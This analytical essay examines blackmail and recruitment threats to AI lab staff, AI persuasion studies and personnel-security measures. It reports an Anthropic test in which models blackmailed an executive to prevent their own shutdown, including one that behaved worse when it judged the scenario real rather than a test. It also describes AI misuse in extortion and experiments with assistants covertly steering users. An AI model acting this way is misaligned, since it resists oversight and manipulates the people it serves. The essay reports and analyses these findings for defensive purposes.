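In a similar case that Anthropic described in August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and to extort them. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt a victim's data, but this criminal threatened to publish it. Claude helped with the break-ins, went through stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes tailored to alarm each one. Some demands exceeded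 $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts involved.

The notes went to organisations, and the criminal wanted money, but working out what a hospital can afford is the same kind of task as working out what an engineer fears. The campaign is good evidence that AI can replace the analysts and writers an extortion group once needed. It is much weaker evidence about recruitment, where the work continues after the threat. Herbig describes a handler's work as managing a spy's anxieties and responding to crises, sometimes for years, which a criminal who wants one payment doesn't have to do.

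Anthropic had published a different kind of evidence two months earlier, from a test with no human blackmailer. Researchers gave a model control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. The researchers ran versions of the scenario on 16 leading models from several developers and counted how often each used the affair to stop the shutdown:

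| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The scenario was contrived, and the model had only a few emails to read, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would find one damaging message among 50,000. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

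Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. However, the scenario has been public since mid-2025, and Claude Opus 4's two rates are a reason to be careful with good results from a test that a model may recognise. The improvement also only makes the engineer's own assistant less likely to threaten her on its own initiative. It does not stop a criminal from running an older or altered model on stolen email.

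### The victim's choice

A simple model of the engineer's decision helps explain why Vassall and Alsop might have acted so differently. In the model, she compares the losses she expects from refusing silently, complying, and reporting the threat to her employer. E is the harm she would suffer if the secret came out. C is the harm from complying, including guilt and the risk of prison. D is the harm from her employer's reaction to a report.

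The chance of exposure depends on what she does. Suppose it is 0.6 if she silently refuses, because the blackmailer may carry out the threat. It is 0.2 if she complies, because the blackmailer then has a reason to keep quiet. After a report it is 0.4, because investigators may scare the blackmailer off but more people now know. All these numbers are invented, as are E = 100, C = 30 and the two values of D in the table:

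| Choice | Expected loss | Harsh employer (D = 40) | Lenient employer (D = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | 0.6E | 60 | 60 |
| Comply | C + 0.2E | **50** | 50 |
| Report | D + 0.4E | 80 | **45** |

With the harsh employer she complies, and with the lenient one she reports. Nothing about the secret or the blackmailer has changed.

Moderate leniency from the employer may not stop her from complying. Reporting beats silent refusal once D is below 20, but it beats compliance only when D is below C − 0.2E, which is 10 here. If her employer's reaction put D at 15, she would still comply. The employer could also make exposure less likely after a report, for instance by involving the police quickly and telling very few colleagues. If that cut the chance of exposure from 0.4 to 0.2, reporting would beat compliance whenever D was below 30.

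A less damaging secret also helps. If C is 30, silent refusal is better than compliance whenever E is below 75, however harsh the employer is. In this way, growing social acceptance of homosexuality would have protected people who never told their employers anything.

Complying looks worse if she expects the blackmailer to make another demand. Two demands at 30 each bring the total harm from complying to 80, compared with 60 for silent refusal. A blackmailer therefore has good reason to promise to make only one demand.

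The promise matters because once the engineer complies, she has a crime to hide as well as an affair. If this doubles E to 200, she loses 120 by refusing the next demand, 70 by complying and 85 by reporting it, even with the lenient employer. Few employers would be as lenient about a crime as about an affair. So she complies again, although she would have reported the first demand. The small favours that Kuo asked of Bergersen work the same way, without a threat.

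The model leaves out most of what blackmail feels like. A frightened person with a deadline doesn't compare expected losses, and shame can make telling anyone seem impossible even when it would do little harm. She doesn't know the probabilities, and the blackmailer will exaggerate them. She may refuse simply because she thinks helping would be wrong. She may also have a fourth option, which is to tell her husband herself. That would be painful but would take away most of the blackmailer's power over her.

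Her guess at D matters more than its true value. Her employer may have privately decided to treat such reports kindly, but if the only colleague she knows who reported anything lost his job soon afterwards, she will assume the worst.

### Employers who create the leverage they fear

For decades the American and British governments made this problem worse for gay employees. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for treating a federal worker as a security risk, and thousands of people lost their jobs. Britain barred gay men and lesbians from posts that required its highest level of vetting. A National Archives talk, *Scandalous case John Vassall*, examines what his case meant in the longer term for gay people in the civil service.

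Officials defended the rules by saying that gay employees were open to blackmail, but the rules raised both E and D. An employee who would be dismissed if her sexuality became known has more to fear from exposure, and she can't safely ask her employer for help.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 points of harm from exposure in the invented example come from losing the job. An employee who reports a threat loses the job at once, and exposure could then do only the other 60 points of harm, so the expected harm from reporting is 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. The expected harm from complying is 50, so she complies. If the employer abolishes the rule, exposure does 60 points of harm and reporting itself does perhaps 5. The expected harm is then 36 for silent refusal, 42 for complying and 29 for reporting, so she reports.

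Abolishing the rule would have removed employees' fear of losing their jobs, the one part of the leverage that the employer controlled. They would still have feared prosecution, their families' reactions and exposure in the newspapers. Alsop had no government job to lose, and he was still frightened enough to write his long account.

There was also little evidence that the rules were catching spies. In 1991 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin reviewed the question in *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, written for the Defense Department research centre that later published Herbig's study. Of 117 known American spies since 1945, six had been identified as gay. Their motives were much like those of the others, mainly money and resentment. Sarbin found no established case of blackmail among them, although one man claimed he had been coerced.

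Six is a small number, and investigators may have missed gay spies who hid their sexuality. The finding also seems to conflict with Herbig's statement that threats to reveal someone's sexual orientation had been one of the two most common ways of coercing Americans into espionage. She doesn't say how many of the coerced spies in her data faced such a threat. Vassall's case shows that the danger was real, but he was British, so he wouldn't appear in any count of American spies.

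Britain dropped its automatic bar on security clearances for gay people in 1991. The US civil service stopped excluding gay applicants in 1975, but agencies could still hold homosexuality against someone who needed a clearance until President Clinton ended the practice in 1995. Current American vetting guidelines let officials discount sexual behaviour that can no longer be used to coerce someone, which gives employees a reason to be open about it.

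An AI lab is unlikely to dismiss staff for an affair or a debt, but it may well dismiss them for pasting confidential code into a private assistant. The lab has good reason to forbid this, and the threat of dismissal will deter some of it. But if staff are certain to be dismissed even when they come forward, the rule gives more leverage to a blackmailer who has stolen their chat history.

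## Recruitment without threats: money, grievance and manipulation

Coercion played some part in only about one in twenty of the American espionage cases that Herbig counted. Most handlers offer their recruits something instead. An engineer who has no damaging secret, or who would report a threat immediately, might still accept a consulting fee, a better job or the attention of someone who seems to value her. Her assistant's record of her hopes and complaints would be more useful to a handler than its record of any secrets. How useful it would be depends on whether such knowledge helps recruiters in practice, and on whether an AI system could use it to persuade her.

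### How the CIA explains recruitment

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Burkett in the CIA's journal, compares two explanations of why people agree to spy. Intelligence officers call the older one MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Money includes what it can buy, such as a child's education. Ideology covers people like Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and drew only her government salary. Ego includes grievance, such as an officer's belief that he missed a promotion because he wouldn't play politics.

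Burkett thinks coercion works poorly. Coerced recruits are often angry, do just enough to avoid punishment, and may double-cross or attack the officer who runs them. CIA training discourages the method. This may also help explain Herbig's low figures, since a service that holds damaging material about someone may still prefer to make a friendly offer.

The case of Aldrich Ames shows what MICE leaves out. In 1985 Ames, a CIA officer close to bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to make a single sale of information for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him and made no threats. Cherkashin told Ames that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and that the KGB couldn't protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames then wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Money explains why he came, but not why he gave away so much more than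 he had planned to sell. (The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had every reason to present himself as a master of his trade.)

Burkett's preferred framework uses six principles from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and fraudsters get people to agree to things. The table's last column gives examples of how a lab employee might encounter each one.

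| Principle | The tendency behind it | What an employee might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should repay a favour | A new contact is generous, then wants something small in return |
| Authority | People defer to status | The contact mentions an impressive title or institution |
| Scarcity | People want what may soon be gone | The offer expires before she can ask anyone about it |
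| Commitment and consistency | People act in line with what they have already said or done | Each request is only slightly bigger than the last |
| Liking | People warm to those who resemble and praise them | A stranger shares her background and admires her work |
| Social proof | People copy others | The contact assures her that other researchers do this too |

Kuo's gradually growing requests to Bergersen fit the commitment principle closely.

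Burkett also writes that a warm relationship can reveal where a person has low self-esteem or feels undervalued, which he calls "key pieces of knowledge for a recruiter". Ideally, the recruit comes to believe that the officer is one of the few people who understand him. An officer normally needs many meetings to learn these vulnerabilities, but a copy of an assistant's record could reveal some of them before the first meeting. The officer would still have to build the relationship.

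In 1942 the CIA's wartime predecessor was already telling its officers to learn a person's interests, weaknesses and character before approaching him. A compromised assistant lets an outsider learn these things faster and more cheaply.

Burkett argues for the newer framework as an experienced practitioner, but he doesn't test it. He gives no figures on whether officers who use it recruit more people, and the CIA would be unlikely to publish them. The psychology experiments behind Cialdini's principles mostly involved ordinary requests, and Burkett illustrates one principle with a story about Cialdini buying two chocolate bars he didn't want from a boy scout.

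### From a troubled employee to an insider

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the same journal in 2015, approach the problem mainly from the employer's side. They reviewed past cases and found a common pattern, which they call the critical path. It has four parts, which tend to occur in this order:

1. The person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
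2. Stressors put pressure on it. They can be personal, professional or financial.
3. The person behaves in ways that worry colleagues, for example by quarrelling, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
4. The employer responds badly, either by doing nothing or by reacting so harshly that the risk goes up.

Thomas Dolce, a US Army civilian employee who spied, described an example of the second part in an interview. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later his wife learned that she had cancer. Most of his espionage took place in the three years before his wife died. Shaw and Sellers give an example of the fourth part. A chief information officer lost his job for spying on executives' communications and attacked the company's systems years later. He said that the security staff who dealt with him had humiliated him.

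Several studies appear to support the model. In one, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over controlled or classified information. In a study of attacks on computer systems, about 80% of offenders had already come to their employer's attention.

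But Shaw and Sellers give no comparable figures for loyal employees. A poor performance review or a stressful office counts as a bad event at work, and a large share of any workforce has experienced one or the other. The 78% and 92% also come from an unpublished manuscript, so outsiders can't easily check how its author counted.

The lack of a comparison group matters because insiders are so rare. Suppose that a lab has 4,000 employees and that four of them will become insiders. The lab uses a warning sign that is present in 92% of insiders and also in some share *f* of everyone else. The chance that a flagged employee is really an insider is

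(0.92 × 4) / (0.92 × 4 + *f* × 3,996).

| Loyal staff with the sign (*f*) | Employees flagged | Chance that a flagged employee is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2,000 | 1 in 540 |
| 10% | about 400 | 1 in 110 |
| 1% | about 44 | 1 in 12 |

Even the best of these invented signs would flag about 40 innocent people, and a bad event at work is probably closer to the top row. Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". They recommend the model for assessing people who have already come to an employer's attention, a group in which a flagged person is more likely to be an insider. If three of the four insiders are among 200 employees whose behaviour has already caused concern, a sign with a 10% error rate would flag about 22 of the 200, and roughly one in eight of those flagged would be an insider, but the lab would miss the fourth insider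 because it would assess only the 200.

Shaw and Sellers also assume a particular kind of insider in their model, writing that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That may be true of most volunteers, but it is hard to apply to the engineer with the affair, who could have a clean record and no grudge until somebody threatened or deceived her.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could score potential recruits in the same way. An outsider who did so would have the same problem with false positives as the employer. Many people who would never betray anyone would have assistants that hold records of debts, a bereavement or complaints about a manager, and each approach to one of them risks a report to the lab's security team. A stolen record would therefore show what an employee wants much more reliably than whether she would commit a crime to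 get it.

### What recruiters knew about the people they approached

In 2014 a Saudi official began cultivating Twitter staff to obtain private information about users. He started slowly, according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019). Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media and celebrities in the Middle East and North Africa, so his job included helping when a public relations firm for the Saudi embassy asked about verifying a news personality's account. Soon afterwards a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs, including the official. The two men exchanged contact details, and the official sent Abouammo photographs from the visit.

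They met again in London that December, and the official gave Abouammo a watch, which Abouammo later valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it. Twitter required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. Within a week of the meeting, Abouammo was looking up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family who had more than a million followers. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* also describes two payments of $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account. The second arrived after Abouammo had left the company, with an apology for the delay, and he asked whether the official wanted anything else from Twitter.

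A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong part of the country. The ruling left his other convictions in place, including the one for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026).

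Prosecutors allege that the operation also recruited a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah. An intermediary who worked for the Saudi royal family flew him to Washington in the spring of 2015, according to PBS's *Saudis recruited Twitter workers to spy on critics*. The US Department of Justice alleged that the scheme mined Twitter's systems for data on known critics and thousands of other users. Both men had access to private user information that they didn't need for their work.

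Abouammo's job gave the official a natural reason to contact him, and two meetings were enough to show that he would accept an expensive present. The official didn't need a private file on him, though better information might have shortened the six months between the office tour and the watch.

Recruiters who work through professional networking sites start out knowing less about their targets. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that people working for China had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. That figure doesn't measure how many approaches succeeded. One such recruiter, a Singaporean named Jun Wei Yeo, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. Yeo used a networking site and a fake consulting company to meet Americans with useful jobs, and paid some of them to write reports. He admitted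 that his Chinese contacts had told him to ask whether people were dissatisfied at work or had money troubles. One man who worked on the F-35B fighter programme told Yeo that he had money troubles.

Of these cases, Yeo's best supports the idea that an assistant's record would help a recruiter. He had to ask people about their jobs and finances, and some told him even though he was a stranger. He could have got the same information from their assistants, without a conversation that might have made them suspicious.

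The criminals who bribed support agents for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase seem to have needed to know hardly anything personal about them. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that the criminals had paid a group of overseas agents to copy customers' records, including names, addresses and images of identity documents. About 69,000 customers were affected. The criminals wanted the records so that they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. The criminals recruited insiders first and got the personal data through them, the reverse of the order in the engineer's story.

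A bribe offered to many modestly paid workers can succeed even if only a few accept, so the criminals had little reason to study any one of them. Frontier AI labs pay their researchers far more than support agents earn, and $100,000 might not tempt someone who owns valuable company shares. Some employees turn down very large sums, as a Tesla worker reportedly did in 2020. A handler has more reason to find out what else these people want, such as recognition, treatment for a sick parent, or a chance to run their own project.

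### Does personal knowledge make AI more persuasive?

A handler could use the engineer's record to decide what to offer her, or give the record to an AI system and have it write to her. Research on AI persuasion has tested the second use much more than the first, and the results conflict.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a clear gain in persuasiveness. In the study, 900 people debated an assigned topic online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

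GPT-4 with the personal details raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked them, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. For two evenly matched persuaders, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise one's chance of winning from 50% to 64.4%. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as a person. Human opponents who received the details did not become more persuasive.

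*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found a much smaller effect from personalization. In tests of 19 models with almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering more than 700 political issues, tailoring the conversation to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasion, and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, made far more difference.

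The second study deserves more weight because it was about 85 times as large and covered many more models and topics. The studies also used different measures, and a large rise in the odds of shifting someone's opinion can correspond to a small average shift. But neither study gave a model the kind of information an assistant holds. A persuader who knows that someone is a 34-year-old graduate who votes for a left-wing party still knows little about her fears and resentments, and would have little use for them in an argument about energy policy anyway.

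Better models may not need personal details to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent models with five groups of human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

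| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

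The AI models were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. An AI conversation contained roughly 37 checkable claims, and the number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

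When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and held it to human-length messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A handler who wants an AI system to pose as a new friend would face the same limits, because an engineer will soon become suspicious of a friend who answers every message within a second and at a length of 300 words. At a believable pace, the system would only match the best human persuaders, but a handler could run hundreds of copies at once. A compromised assistant doesn't face these limits, since its user already expects long, instant answers.

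In the fourth study, participants talked to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three studies rated their attitudes five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Handlers need people to keep cooperating, sometimes for years, so a single persuasive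 conversation would achieve little. Nobody yet knows whether daily conversations would sustain the effect.

### Steering a user through her own assistant

An outsider who controls the engineer's assistant can influence her without introducing themselves. Zhan and colleagues built chatbots that drew out personal information. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant with a hidden aim can change what people choose.

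In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants and to either financial or emotional decisions. Each person considered three invented situations, such as a purchase or a conflict with someone, and rated four options before and after discussing them with the assistant. One option was the best and the others were harmful, such as buying a product with more features than the person needed or blaming oneself for the conflict. The neutral assistant tried to help. The other two secretly favoured a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of established psychological tactics.

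| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional | Users who mentioned signs of a hidden motive (financial / emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% / 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% / 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim added more than 26 percentage points. The list of tactics added nothing further and seems to have made users of the financial assistant more suspicious. An outsider who took over an assistant might therefore need no psychological expertise to influence its user. Most people who used a manipulative assistant still called it helpful, so a lab can't count on its employees to notice one.

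Each group had only about 40 people, and their choices had no effect on their lives. Sabour and colleagues also rightly excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experience distressing, which removed some of the people a real manipulator would find easiest to influence.

All these experiments are weak evidence about betrayal. Someone who changes her mind about a tax policy or picks the wrong product loses almost nothing, whereas an engineer who hands over her lab's research risks her career and freedom, lets down people she works with every day, and has to keep lying afterwards. She also has time to think, and may have friends who notice that something is wrong. Even for ordinary actions, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and the largest sacrifice anyone made in their own experiments was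 £1. No ethics board would allow the direct test, in which an AI system tries to persuade real employees to steal secrets.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey in which eight experts disagreed about which cases of AI persuading lab staff were riskiest.

However, recruiters seldom ask for a betrayal at the start. Kuo asked Fondren for opinion papers, and Yeo asked his contacts for reports. Agreeing to write a paid report for a pleasant new client is much more like the choices in these experiments than copying model weights would be. An assistant could influence whether an engineer agrees by describing the client as reputable or advising her that she needn't mention the work to her employer. No experiment has tested whether people who take such a first step because of an AI's advice go on to take the next one.

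The closest real case involved no outsider. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Chail brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case is evidence that an assistant can strengthen a user's existing intention, but not that it can create one. A lab employee who was already inclined to accept a stranger's offer and asked her assistant whether she should would be in a somewhat similar position.

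## Vetting, reporting and support for staff

Personnel security covers the vetting, reporting rules, monitoring and support meant to keep trusted staff trustworthy. Through it, a lab can find out about an employee's troubles before a stranger exploits them, make it safe for her to report being approached, and help with the troubles themselves. The lab can't stop strangers from writing to her, and it has little say over what she tells her own AI assistant at home. Governments developed most of these practices for people who handle state secrets, and the evidence for them is largely case histories and practitioners' judgment.

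### Vetting

Pre-employment screening checks applicants' identity, job history and any relevant criminal record. A clearance investigation goes much further. Applicants answer a long questionnaire about relatives, debts, foreign travel and drug use, investigators interview people who know them, and an official weighs the results against the 13 American guidelines. Under continuous vetting, checks go on after clearance is granted. The US government used to rely on periodic reinvestigations of clearance holders, every five or ten years, and now also runs automated searches that can pick up an arrest or an unpaid debt soon after it happens.

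Screening is most useful for keeping out infiltrators, and labs do face them. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, which screening does nothing to prevent. In the British study of 120 insider cases, only 6% involved deliberate infiltration. The engineer would have passed any check on her first day, because she had neither the debts nor the affair yet. Continuous vetting might reveal the debts, but the lab would not learn about the affair unless she or somebody else mentioned it.

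A vulnerability gives a blackmailer less leverage if the employer already knows about it, because the blackmailer can no longer threaten to tell the employer. In the model of the victim's choice, the harm from exposure no longer includes losing her job. But the blackmailer can still tell her husband, and she still has her debts, so a bribe would tempt her as much as before. Vetting therefore does more against coercion than against offers of money, which are far more common in the espionage cases. Even against coercion, it works only if employees expect to keep their jobs after an honest answer. If they expect dismissal, some will lie, and a blackmailer could then threaten to reveal the lie too.

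A full investigation of every employee would be slow and intrusive, and most staff couldn't do enough damage to justify it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes to grade vetting by access, as the US government does for its own posts:

| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Checks of legal status and of official lists of restricted people |
| Staff who query unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks | A deeper review of contacts with certain foreign countries |
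| The few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards | The most rigorous scrutiny, which could include a version of the 13 guidelines, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

The article is about foreign employees and export controls, but a lab could use similar tiers to set the level of vetting for all its staff. The tiers are better suited to protecting model weights than research insights. A researcher who can explain the lab's best training method in a half-hour call may have no permission to move weights, and would then be placed in a lower tier than an engineer who maintains the servers.

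A lab also can't search intelligence files, so a thorough investigation needs the government's help. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) listed wider access to government vetting programmes among the options for voluntary cooperation. They expected voluntary cooperation as a whole to bring less security than binding standards. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. According to Just Security, the memorandum lists help with personnel vetting as one kind of assistance that may be provided.

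### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy runs a much stricter system, the Human Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. Under the program, the department repeatedly assesses whether they are currently fit for the work, whereas a clearance is based on a judgment about their past.

The regulation, as published in the eCFR (the official online edition of US federal rules), requires a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's highest. Participants have a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and they can't have used a hallucinogen in the five years before applying. The department's *What Is the HRP?* adds that the psychological evaluation includes a test every third year. People in some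 designated positions must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph (lie detector) test, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

One management official considers all the results together. A supervisor may have noticed that an employee has become short-tempered, and a doctor may have noticed that she has stopped sleeping, but neither would think of it as a security matter. An official who sees both might ask her what is wrong before an outsider does. If a supervisor doubts an employee's reliability, the department can take her off sensitive duties while it investigates. Under the programme's rules, this is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay.

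No public study seems to compare the programme's members with similar workers outside it, and a difference would be hard to detect because insiders are so rare. If a workforce would normally produce one insider every ten years on average, and the programme had no effect, there would still be about a 37% chance of going ten years without one. A decade without an insider is therefore weak evidence that the programme works.

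The drawbacks are easier to see. Participants sign releases and waivers, and much of their medical information ends up near the people who decide whether they can keep working. Nuclear weapons workers have few other employers, but an AI researcher who dislikes annual psychological evaluations can get a similar job nearby. A lab could probably justify something like this programme only for a handful of roles, if the law allowed it at all.

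### The duty to report blackmail

Self-reporting means that an employee tells her employer's security team about a vulnerability, a contact or a threat. In the United States, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 makes it compulsory for anyone who holds a national security clearance or a sensitive position, and it covers all executive branch agencies, according to NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*. The directive is a companion to the one that contains the 13 guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence signed it on 14 December 2016, according to ODNI's briefing *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, and it took effect on 12 June 2017. A federal rule of February 2021 sets out the requirements for defence contractors, and government inspectors now check compliance during their security reviews, according to DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees those contractors.

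Reporting duties grow with the level of clearance. Mondaq's *New Reporting Requirements for Foreign Travel and Foreign Contacts by Government Contractors* says that people with a Secret clearance must report arrests, bankruptcies, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and attempts to blackmail or coerce them into giving up classified information. National Law Review lists attempts at "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement", so a friendly offer also counts. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, says that clearance holders must also report large debts and windfalls.

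This duty interrupts step 4 at the first contact, before the employee has done anything wrong. It also makes reporting less awkward, because she can tell herself she is following a rule, as she would when declaring a gift, without having to decide that a pleasant new acquaintance is a spy.

The directive would seldom apply at an AI lab, because most of a lab's secrets are not classified. A lab that wrote its own version would also need broader wording, since a blackmailer may begin by asking for money or a small favour without mentioning secrets. The lab should also accept late reports. If the rules required the engineer to declare her debts in March and she didn't, by June the stranger can also threaten to reveal that she broke a rule.

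The duty to report colleagues is harder to defend. The directive requires contractors to report a colleague who has unexplained wealth, heavy debts, or apparent mental health problems that might affect how she protects secrets. Colleagues may well be the first to notice that an engineer is in trouble, but if she knows they have to report her, she will hide her troubles from the people best placed to help.

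Even patchy reporting can protect a lab from a handler who approaches several people. In MITRE's experiment, employees reported at most 39% of the suspicious messages they received. If five employees each had a 39% chance of reporting the same handler, and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. With a 10% chance each, it would still be about 41%. A stolen assistant record could help a handler avoid most of this risk by showing which one person is most promising to approach, and this is one of the more worrying uses of such a record.

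### What makes staff report

The best-known success involved a bribe. In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian national, contacted a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's factory near Reno, Nevada, whom he had met some years before. He travelled to the United States, took the employee and some colleagues on a trip to Lake Tahoe, and then offered the employee $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malware on the company's network. The people behind him planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it.

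The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee then kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents listened. The agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles in August. He pleaded guilty the following March, and a judge sentenced him to the ten months he had already served.

An early report therefore stopped the attack and caught the recruiter. But the Tesla employee had only received an offer, had done nothing wrong, and could expect thanks for reporting it. The engineer would have a harder choice, because she can't explain the threat to her employer without mentioning the affair. The lab could make reporting easier for her in several ways, beginning with limiting how many people find out.

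An employee is more likely to come forward if she can do so without telling her manager, and if the lab has said in advance who will be told what. The lab can't promise complete secrecy, because the police may need to know. Joseph Alsop asked for his account to be kept in a special file, but it still circulated in Washington. A lab could at least give her someone to consult, such as an outside lawyer, before she makes a formal report.

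She also needs to believe that she won't automatically lose her job or her access if she reports. American aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots who accidentally break a rule can report it to a system that NASA runs, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The system has received more than two million reports. The waiver excludes crimes, and NASA removes names from the reports, which a lab's security team can't do if it has to protect the person reporting. But a lab could still promise lighter treatment to anyone who pastes code into a private assistant and admits it before the lab finds out. Some people would take advantage of this, but the lab would also learn about leaks it would otherwise have missed.

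Deciding what access a blackmailed employee should keep is more difficult. A security team would be reckless to leave someone under active blackmail in sole charge of model weights. Temporarily removing the person from that work on full pay, as the nuclear programme does, is a reasonable compromise, although colleagues may notice the sudden change of project.

The lab has to respond quickly because blackmailers set deadlines. A reporting inbox checked only on weekdays is little use to someone whose deadline is Sunday night. The lab needs somebody on call, and that person should already know whom to contact at the FBI.

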